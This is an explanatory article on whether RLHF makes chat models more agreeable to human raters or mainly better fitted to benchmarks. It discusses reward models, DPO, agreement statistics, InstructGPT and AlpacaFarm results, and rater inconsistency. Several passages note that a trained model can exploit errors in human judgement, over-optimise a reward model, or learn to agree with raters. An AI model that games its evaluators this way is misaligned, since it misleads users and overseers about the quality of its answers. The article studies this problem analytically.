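# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback improve a model's agreement with human evaluators, or mainly its fit to benchmarks?

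## What the question asks and how it could be answered

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Early experiments, around 2017, used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It became famous in late 2022, when OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT, and most chat models since then have gone through some form of it.

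Chat models usually score better after RLHF, but what the better score means is disputed. People may like the new answers more. The answers may also be right more often, which is a separate matter because people sometimes like wrong answers. Or the model may only fit the test better, because it has learned the format or length that the test rewards, or even the test questions themselves. A new chat model also rarely differs from the old one in RLHF alone. It usually has a newer base model and newer training data, which account for part of the gain.

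### From base model to chat model

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learnt only to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, treated the same prompt as a question and answered it in two sentences, with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

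Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a base model to answer instructions. Developers collect example answers, called instruction data, and train the model to imitate them word by word. The standard pipeline adds two more steps after SFT. It goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built from the base model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and compared the model's outputs. SFT used about 13,000 prompts and the comparison step used 33,000. A contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at once, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. The last step used another 31,000 prompts but no human labels, because a model scored the outputs.

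That scoring model is the reward model. It is a language model with its output changed, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its training rests on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person who sees prompt $x$ prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. $r(x,y)$ is the score, or reward, of an answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so a single reward has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the scores to give high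 probability to the choices people made, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost.

In the final step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically PPO (proximal policy optimisation), shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. The aim is to maximise

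$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model from which it started. The first term is the average score of the answers that $\pi$ writes. The second is a penalty for drift. The KL divergence takes the answers that $\pi$ now writes and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each has become than it was under the starting model; it is zero if nothing has changed. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift: a large value keeps the model close to its starting point, a small one leaves it free to chase reward. The penalty is there because the reward model learnt from answers much like those of the SFT model, and its scores become unreliable far away from them. Training too hard leads to over-optimisation, where the reward-model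 score still climbs but human approval or correctness no longer does.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the separate reward model is unnecessary. In the optimal solution to the objective above, the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so one can substitute the scaled log ratio for $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons, as an ordinary classification problem. This method, DPO, keeps the same objective and the same assumption about preferences. It learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas PPO has the model generate new answers during training.

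In current practice, preference training is one of several stages. Lambert places it between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. All training after the initial text prediction is called post-training, and people who speak loosely of a model "after RLHF" often mean the model after all of post-training.

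### Four things that go by the name of agreement

The claim that RLHF improves agreement with human evaluators is most naturally a claim about win rate. For a fixed set of prompts, reference model and pool of judges, the win rate is the probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to the reference model's, averaged over the prompts and both models' answers. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a reason to use it as the main measure. They set two conditions for any score based on preference data. A model that gives a better-liked answer must score higher, and each prompt and answer must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only win rate meets both, apart from variants that transform the preference probabilities without changing their order.

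The proof does not show whether the judges have good judgment. Whoever runs the test also chooses the prompts, the opponent and the judges, and changing any of them changes the result. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and that the labellers were mainly English speakers.

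Agreement can also refer to the reward model rather than the language model, in which case it is the share of fresh comparisons where the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the person chose. A reward model may do well on familiar kinds of answers but badly on the new kind that a language model learns to write to get higher scores. The Bradley-Terry formula is another source of error. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the formula requires them to prefer A to C 77.8% of the time, as Zhang and Ranganath point out, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5). Real people's preferences don't have to follow this rule, and different people want different things. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, at times treats each annotator as having their own hidden reward function. A single reward model fitted to all of them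 may then fail to match any one of them.

Another question is whether the tuned language model itself ranks answers as people do, by assigning a higher probability to the answer people preferred. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested this on chat models of the time, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. They found that most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets, where random guessing would average 50%.

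The objective is part of the reason. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the better answer, perfect training multiplies the model's starting odds of writing that answer rather than the worse one by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. Suppose, for example, that the starting model is 100 times more likely to write the worse answer, 60% of raters prefer the better one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so even a perfectly trained model is still more likely to write the worse answer. But the objective cannot be the main cause. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically have brought Tülu 2 7B DPO to 97%, after a correction for answer length, but the model reached 53%.

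These results do not show that people disliked the models' answers. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, while the model was still close to its starting point, but moved in opposite directions once it had moved far enough away. Preference datasets contain pairs of answers that somebody else wrote, and a model can assign odd probabilities to text it would hardly ever produce. Win rate is the figure that matters to a person reading the model's own answers.

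The last sense of agreement is whether evaluators' approval tracks correctness. Testing this takes a standard independent of their impressions, such as an answer key or a full set of program tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists among the method's disputed risks that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. In a made-up example, a model gets 50 of 100 answers right before training, and evaluators call 60 right. After training it still gets 50 right, but evaluators call 70 right. They have gone from approving at least 10 wrong answers to approving at least 20. Approval has risen with no gain in correctness, even if the reward model predicted every verdict.

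### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of that data agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices, so these rates are less impressive than they look.

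Disagreement between labellers also limits how accurately any reward model can predict an individual labeller's choices. If the same share of labellers sides with the majority on every pair of responses, that share must be about 84% for two randomly chosen labellers to agree 72.6% of the time. A reward model that always chose the majority's answer would then match an individual labeller about 84% of the time, and no model could do better without knowing who is rating. If the share varies from pair to pair, the limit is lower.

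Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. In the notation of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of misconduct by coding agents,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $P_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each judge uses each label. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the InstructGPT labellers picked the first and the second answer equally often, $P_e$ is 0.5, and their agreement rates come to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55.

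Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. If two judges each flag 2 runs out of 100 as violations, and never the same ones, they agree on 96 runs. Chance alone would give an expected 96.08, so kappa is −0.02. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Gemini-3-Flash, used as an LLM judge (a language model in place of a person), reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on one type of violation but fell just below zero on two types that seldom occur. Raw agreement and kappa can also differ widely in less extreme cases. One study in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reported a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

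An LLM judge's agreement with humans should be compared with how often humans agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports both rates for the task of deciding whether a response broke a given rule. The LLM judge agreed with six annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). On that task, the judge agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other, though the rate between annotators is based on only 90 comparisons. Choosing which of two essays one prefers is less clearly defined than applying a rule, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers for preferences.

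### Three kinds of benchmark

"Fit to benchmarks" is also ambiguous, because benchmarks differ in who or what scores them. A static benchmark, such as MMLU, has fixed questions with known answers, so it can be scored without a judge. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. It measures only whether answers are correct, so a model can become much more pleasant to use without scoring any better on it.

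Other benchmarks use open-ended prompts and have an LLM judge score the answers or compare them with those of a reference model. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are the best-known early examples. These benchmarks estimate human approval at low cost, but the estimate is accurate only to the extent that the judge rates answers as people would, including the kinds of answers that models start to give once developers optimize for the benchmark.

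The remaining kind consists of human votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the main one, now called Arena. A visitor to its website types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena had collected more than 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), and it turns them into ratings with methods that include Bradley-Terry. Reward modelling uses the same formula, but to score individual answers rather than whole models. An Arena rating in effect summarises a model's win rates against all the others.

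For this kind of benchmark, the two halves of the title question partly overlap. A developer who succeeds in training a model to please Arena's voters improves both its fit to the benchmark and its agreement with human evaluators, in this case the people who vote on Arena about the prompts they type there. A higher Arena score cannot show whether other people with other prompts would share their verdict, so settling that requires new evaluators and new prompts.

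Older figures from *Auto-Arena* (2024) show how much the kinds of evaluation differ. The paper compared how several benchmarks ranked nine models with how Arena's voters ranked them, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Benchmark | Scoring | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | answer key | 0.37 |
| MMLU | answer key | 0.56 |
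| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | LLM judge | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge | 0.86 |

With only nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The figures for the static tests are therefore consistent with no relation, and the order among the three LLM-judged tests means little. The broad pattern is still plausible. It does not make the static tests worse, because they were not designed to measure what voters like.

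### Where else a gain can come from

Suppose a company announces that it used RLHF to train a chat model that beats its predecessor. At least four other factors could explain the improvement.

A model may also improve because its base model is stronger. Lambert says post-training can improve a model a great deal, but within limits set by the base model. In his example, the Allen Institute for AI changed only the post-training for the second version of its small model OLMoE Instruct, and the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. The base model can't explain that gain, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from RLHF, because post-training also includes the instruction data.

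Better instruction data is therefore a rival explanation, and that data has changed a lot. InstructGPT used about 13,000 example prompts, mostly with answers written by people. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used around a million examples, most of them generated by stronger models.

Benchmark questions may also have contaminated the training data. They appear on public web pages that developers scrape for training text, and users paste them into chats that may later be used for training. Contamination can occur at any stage of training, including in the preference comparisons.

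Finally, the judge may be biased. Chen and colleagues note that the preferred answer in comparison data is usually the longer one. If a judge, human or machine, prefers length for its own sake, a model can score higher by writing more.

These rival explanations have different implications for whether the answers improved. If the apparent gain comes from a stronger base model or better instruction data, the answers may truly have improved, and the only error is crediting RLHF. If it comes from contamination or a biased judge, there may be no improvement. RLHF can also train a bias into the model, since a reward model trained on the choices of people who like long answers will reward length.

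An invented example shows one way to divide the credit for a higher benchmark score, and why this is harder than it looks. An old chat model, trained with SFT only, scores 40. Its successor, with a new base model, new instruction data and RLHF, scores 60. The developers also trained two intermediate models without RLHF. The new base model scores 50 with the old instruction data and 56 with the new data. Subtracting each score from the next attributes 10 points to the base model, 6 to the instruction data and 4 to RLHF.

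The 4 depends on RLHF coming last. Suppose somebody trains the four missing combinations as well and gets the (equally invented) scores in the right-hand part of this table:

| Base model | Instruction data | Without RLHF | With RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 40 | 49 |
| new | old | 50 | 57 |
| old | new | 44 | 51 |
| new | new | 56 | 60 |

If we start again from 40 but add RLHF first, it adds 9 points, the new base then adds 8 and the new data adds 3. The total is still 20, but RLHF's share has more than doubled. Good instruction data and RLHF may fix some of the same faults, such as rambling or ignoring the requested format, and whichever is added first gets the credit for fixing them. Averaging over all six possible orders gives roughly 9.7 points to the base model, 6.7 to RLHF and 3.7 to the data, but this average is a convention. The effect of RLHF depends on the model it is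 added to: it adds 4 points to today's model and would have added 9 to the old one.

So one needs to test every combination of old and new, with and without RLHF, not just a chain of intermediate models. One also needs to know how noisy the scores are. Lambert cites Olmo 3's developers, who found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of the open model's post-training evaluations when the test set-up was unchanged. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and a gain of 4 points is less than twice that.

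Even the full table cannot show whether contamination or the choice of judge affected the scores. If the scores are win rates from an LLM judge that favors long answers, and RLHF makes answers longer, the 4-point gain might shrink to 1 when answers of equal length are compared. The eight scores alone would not reveal this. Researchers would need to score all eight models several times, using questions written after the models were trained and human evaluators as well as an LLM judge, and check the answers against a key wherever one exists. Outsiders cannot do this for the leading commercial models because their makers have not released the full details of their training. The public evidence consists of comparisons that hold one or two of the causes fixed while the rest vary.

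## InstructGPT: human raters preferred it while benchmark scores fell

Every model that Ouyang and colleagues compared in the 2022 InstructGPT experiments began as GPT-3, in one of three sizes (1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters). They published human preferences and static benchmark scores for each stage of training. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the experiment is still relevant because human approval rose while many benchmark scores fell.

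### What the raters preferred

Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with the company's models. OpenAI split the data by customer, so no customer had prompts in both the training data and the test set of about 3,200 prompts. About 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, the main tasks in public benchmarks.

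Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it is only a base model, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested it with a few-shot prefix, which uses worked examples to get it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score. Raters preferred InstructGPT to this prompted GPT-3 in 71 ± 4% of comparisons. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the prefix.

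Raters preferred the models trained with PPO, followed by the SFT model, prompted GPT-3, and plain GPT-3. Some of the gain therefore came before reinforcement learning, first from a good prompt and then from training the model to imitate example answers. PPO added a good deal more. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, where 50% would mean no difference.

The published win rates are not enough to calculate each stage's exact share, because they do not combine as the Bradley-Terry formula requires. For example, the SFT model won about 70.2% of comparisons with a version of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN, a collection of public tasks. By the formula, InstructGPT should then beat the FLAN version 87% of the time (odds of 2.76 × 2.36 = 6.5), but it won 78% of direct comparisons.

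The comparison with SFT is also imperfect. The SFT model that raters evaluated was trained for sixteen passes over the example answers. PPO started from a different SFT model, trained for two passes with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 framework for comparing training methods, isolates the feedback step better.

Some of the raters' judgments were closer to measuring correctness than preference. On tasks where an answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarization, they found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

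On one benchmark, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the model's automatic score rose by more than human judgement supported. By automatic scoring, the largest GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers to 25% of the questions and the largest InstructGPT to 69%. Human evaluators found a small but significant improvement. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. They wrote in the preprint that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the conference version they wrote only "more often".

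### Training on public tasks instead

If raters' approval came from skill at benchmark tasks, training on such tasks should produce it. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language-processing datasets with instructions attached, using about a million examples from each. For each collection, they kept the version with the highest reward-model score. This selection, if anything, favoured these models in the comparison.

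Raters liked the FLAN and T0 models about as much as prompted GPT-3 and less than the SFT model, which was trained on only 13,000 prompts. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of direct comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. Public datasets favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, which are a small part of what customers want, and the prompts in these datasets are less varied than those of real users.

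The FLAN and T0 results show that a model can be trained extensively on public tasks and still disappoint people who want a story or a list of ideas. Benchmark skills could still be useful to customers.

### The losses on public benchmarks

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at several of those public tasks. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

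| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers in a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
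| RTE (whether a passage supports a claim) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The PPO model scored about 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD v2 and 13 below on translation, but 10 above it on RTE. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax, meaning that training a model to do what its users want makes it worse at other tasks. SFT contributed to the losses as well as reinforcement learning. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after SFT, and then only a little further, to 13.1, after PPO.

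The remedy was to go on training the model on GPT-3's original text during PPO. Besides the reward and the penalty for drift, the objective then has a third term:

$$\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

This term is larger when the model gives a high probability to ordinary text from GPT-3's training data, and the constant $\gamma$, here 27.8, sets its weight. "InstructGPT" normally means the models trained with this term.

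The extra text reversed most of the declines, as the last column shows. DROP and translation stayed below GPT-3, as did SQuAD v2 when the prompt contained no worked examples (59.9 against 64.3). Raising the penalty for drift instead did not work. Even with $\beta$ at 2.0, a hundred times its default, the smallest model did not recover on SQuAD v2 and DROP, and its reward dropped sharply.

The repair raised the SQuAD v2 score by 18 points but hardly changed raters' approval. This is better evidence than the losses alone, because it shows that benchmark scores could rise or fall a long way without a matching change in approval. If "mainly fit to benchmarks" refers to static benchmarks, it is the wrong description of InstructGPT.

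But the human evaluation was also a test, and it closely resembled the training. The prompts for both came from the Playground, whose customers got access through a waitlist that started with OpenAI employees. The contractors who labelled the training data also did the main evaluation, although they put helpfulness first when labelling and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

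Ouyang and colleagues also ran the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself, which are often the opening of a text for the model to continue. The results did not change significantly, though InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. Because these prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, this check cannot rule out that the gain holds only for that kind of user.

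OpenAI told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT learnt to hedge as a result. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict it accurately. A model can likewise learn to be agreeable if its raters like agreement.

### New raters and the limits of agreement

OpenAI hired a second group of raters, who produced no training data, to test whether InstructGPT suited only the people who had trained it. They ranked the models in much the same order as the first group and also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

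The second group came from the same suppliers as the first, the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, so this is a test with new individuals from a similar workforce. The original raters had passed a screening test that selected them partly for agreement with OpenAI's researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. The second group took no such test, so the screening can't explain the result.

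Tests of the reward model gave a similar result. Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was held out once. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6% of the time.

Those figures are close to the 73 to 77% rate at which the raters agreed with each other, so the reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would have. Disagreement among raters limits accuracy to at most about 84% for the original group, so the model still had some room to improve.

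Disagreement among raters also makes a win rate ambiguous. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the SFT model could mean that every rater prefers it on 73.4% of prompts and nobody does on the rest, so two raters would always agree. It could also mean that on each prompt, 73.4% of raters prefer it, so two raters would agree only 61% of the time. In that case, InstructGPT would leave more than a quarter of people worse off, possibly the same people each time. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but finding it requires repeated judgements of the same pair, and OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one person to save money.

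### Whether raters agree with themselves

Raters may disagree because they want different things or because their own judgements are inconsistent. If all raters had the same preferences but each made a mistake 16% of the time, any two would agree on 73% of pairs, about as often as OpenAI's contractors did.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for unsteady judgements in two datasets. In the first, PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), people from many backgrounds talked with chatbots and scored the replies. In the second, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100.

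Ghafouri and colleagues searched each dataset for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% of those in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is uncertain because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies, and in the other 71 the person may have given a better answer a better score. A check in the appendix, with the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of pairs, gave a rate of 55%.

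In the 44 clearest cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54 on two occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, a survey-research term for answers people give without having a view. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. The classification rests on the researchers' reading of each exchange. They examined only inconsistent cases, so the counts don't show how common either kind is overall.

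PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words. There were only three such pairs, and 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

To see whether inconsistency affects the labels, they calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater. For a theme such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of the rater's scores on that theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores, chosen at random. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. They then split the raters at the median ratio. The half with lower ratios, whom they treat as more consistent, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

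Ghafouri and colleagues next simulated small labelling panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful, with 50 as the threshold. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts. Panels from the less consistent half differed on 11.

According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. That figure seems to be the sum of the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Filtering keeps only the more consistent half, so the relevant figure is 17 prompts, or about 11%.

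Even the 11% is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline prompts, where a small change in the panel can change the majority verdict. The simulation also didn't include panels from a randomly chosen half of the raters, so we can't tell how many verdicts would change by chance.

The ratio is also open to doubt. A rater who carefully distinguishes the dataset's mild prompts from its severe ones within a theme gets a high ratio, while one who reacts to the theme and ignores the details gets a low one. The filter may therefore remove some of the more attentive raters.

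These datasets also differ from RLHF as developers usually practise it. The PluriHarms raters judged prompts, not answers, and both analyses use scores on a scale, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. A rater whose scores drift from day to day may still choose the same answer from a pair every time. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one answer is clearly better, and they leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

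They do make a good case for asking raters the same question twice, which they estimate would add 5 to 10% to the cost of labelling. Random slips mostly average out over thousands of comparisons, but if many raters are sensitive to wording in the same way, a reward model will learn that sensitivity as though it were a preference.

### Whose preferences the model learns

Even if the raters' preferences were stable, they would still reflect a particular group of people. Nineteen of OpenAI's contractors answered a demographic survey. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and roughly nine in ten had a university degree.

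In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of the American public to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the options with the shares of respondents who chose them. A score of 1 means a perfect match on every question.

The largest GPT-3 base model matched very conservative and very liberal respondents about equally well, with scores of 0.772 and 0.768. Text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF, matched both groups less well, especially the very conservative one, with scores of 0.661 and 0.711. Santurkar and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback also shifted towards the views of educated and wealthy people, relative to other groups.

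The measure itself partly explains the drop in the overall match. If people split 60 to 40 between two options, a model that always picks the more popular one scores 0.6, while a model that guesses at random scores 0.9. Text-davinci-003 tended to put nearly all its probability on one option, and expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Ada, a small base model, best matched all five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal, but this doesn't mean it understood the public best.

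The tilt towards liberals is harder to explain in this way, but it's not clear that the raters caused it. The models differed in more than their feedback training, and their makers had not fully described that training. All nine models, including those with no feedback training, matched people aged 65 and over poorly, so a lack of older raters can't fully explain that poor match. Choosing an option in a poll is also a different task from writing an answer that people like, so a conservative user may well prefer text-davinci-003's help with a cover letter to GPT-3's.

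In the newer PluriHarms ratings, Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to rate prompts as less harmful, while people who had experienced more online abuse rated them as more harmful. Replacing one group of raters with another could therefore shift the average rating.

Yet the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Most of the variation in this dataset lies between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain, but the small figures also suggest that a demographically balanced panel would not by itself capture what individuals think. Safety models predicted the ratings significantly better once Li and colleagues adapted them to individual raters. A standard reward model cannot adapt in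 this way because it gives an answer the same score for every reader.

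## Controlled experiments: one starting model, with and without feedback training

InstructGPT's win over the SFT model may not be due to feedback alone, because PPO had started from a different SFT model. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *AlpacaFarm* by applying several feedback methods to the same SFT model, which they trained from Meta's LLaMA 7B.

### AlpacaFarm: what feedback added

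The instructions came from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with example answers. Dubois and colleagues used 10,000 for SFT. For each of another 10,000, the SFT model wrote two answers and a crowdworker chose the better one. The researchers used another 20,000, without labels, for PPO training and 2,000 for tuning the settings, and kept the last 10,000 in reserve.

The test set has 805 simple instructions, such as "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression", taken from five public collections. Each needs only one reply. The reference model is OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

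The human judgements came from 16 crowdworkers out of a pool of 34. Each of the 16 had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a set of trial questions. A second set of win rates came from 13 simulated judges, which the team made by prompting OpenAI's models in different ways.

| Model | Human judges (%) | Simulated judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no further training | 6.5 | 11.3 |
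| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3 | 36.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| SFT on 10,000, then on the preferred answers | 37.9 | 36.6 |
| SFT on 10,000, best of 1,024 answers | 50.7 | 45.0 |
| SFT on 10,000, then PPO | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| ChatGPT (early 2023) | 52.9 | 61.4 |

Most of the gain came from SFT, which raised the human win rate from 6.5% to 44.3%. PPO added another 10.8 points. The standard error of each figure is at most 1.8 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

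More instruction data of the same kind doesn't explain the improvement either. The model in the third row was trained on example answers to all 52,000 instructions, including those used for PPO, but people liked it no better than the model trained on 10,000. Its win rate was 3.6 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. Further SFT on the answers that people had preferred didn't help. Using the reward model did help, even without further training of the language model. In the best-of-1,024 method, the SFT model writes 1,024 answers and the reward model picks one, which raised the win rate to 50.7%.

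PPO also raised the average length of answers from the SFT model's 278 characters to 637. (Dubois and colleagues give the second figure in tokens, but they capped answers at 300 tokens, so they must mean characters.) The crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, so some of the 10.8 points may reflect length rather than content.

### The small model that people preferred to ChatGPT

In the human column, a model with 7 billion parameters scores 2.2 points above ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues wrote that they did not expect such a model to be substantially better. Crowdworkers compared each model with text-davinci-003 rather than comparing the two directly, and the gap is smaller than its standard error of about 2.4 points, so the two are effectively tied.

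Even a tie would be surprising. Dubois and colleagues attribute the result to their instruction that ChatGPT keep its answers under 1,000 characters, so that they would fit into the simulated judges' prompts. Without that limit, ChatGPT reached a win rate of 89% on AlpacaEval, AlpacaFarm's successor with a slightly different LLM judge, compared with 44% for the PPO model.

But length can't explain why the simulated judges put ChatGPT well ahead, since they liked long answers too. One likely reason is that the two columns describe different PPO models. People judged a model trained on human comparisons, while the simulated judges scored one trained on simulated comparisons. People also put the best model trained on simulated comparisons below ChatGPT, with a win rate of only 43%. The simulated judges may also have been biased, because Dubois and colleagues found that such judges favour answers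 from the model they are built on.

Training on simulated feedback raised the model's win rate with simulated judges from 36.7% to 46.8%, but its win rate with people was 43%, about the same as the 44% after SFT. A team that used only simulated judges would have reported a clear improvement on its benchmark that people didn't see.

A quarter of the simulated feedback labels were flipped at random to imitate human inconsistency. PPO trained on labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt did better, scoring 50% with human evaluators, but did worse than PPO trained on human comparisons.

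### How reward and approval part company

These results come from models that the researchers stopped training at a good moment. Longer training leads to over-optimisation, which has two ingredients.

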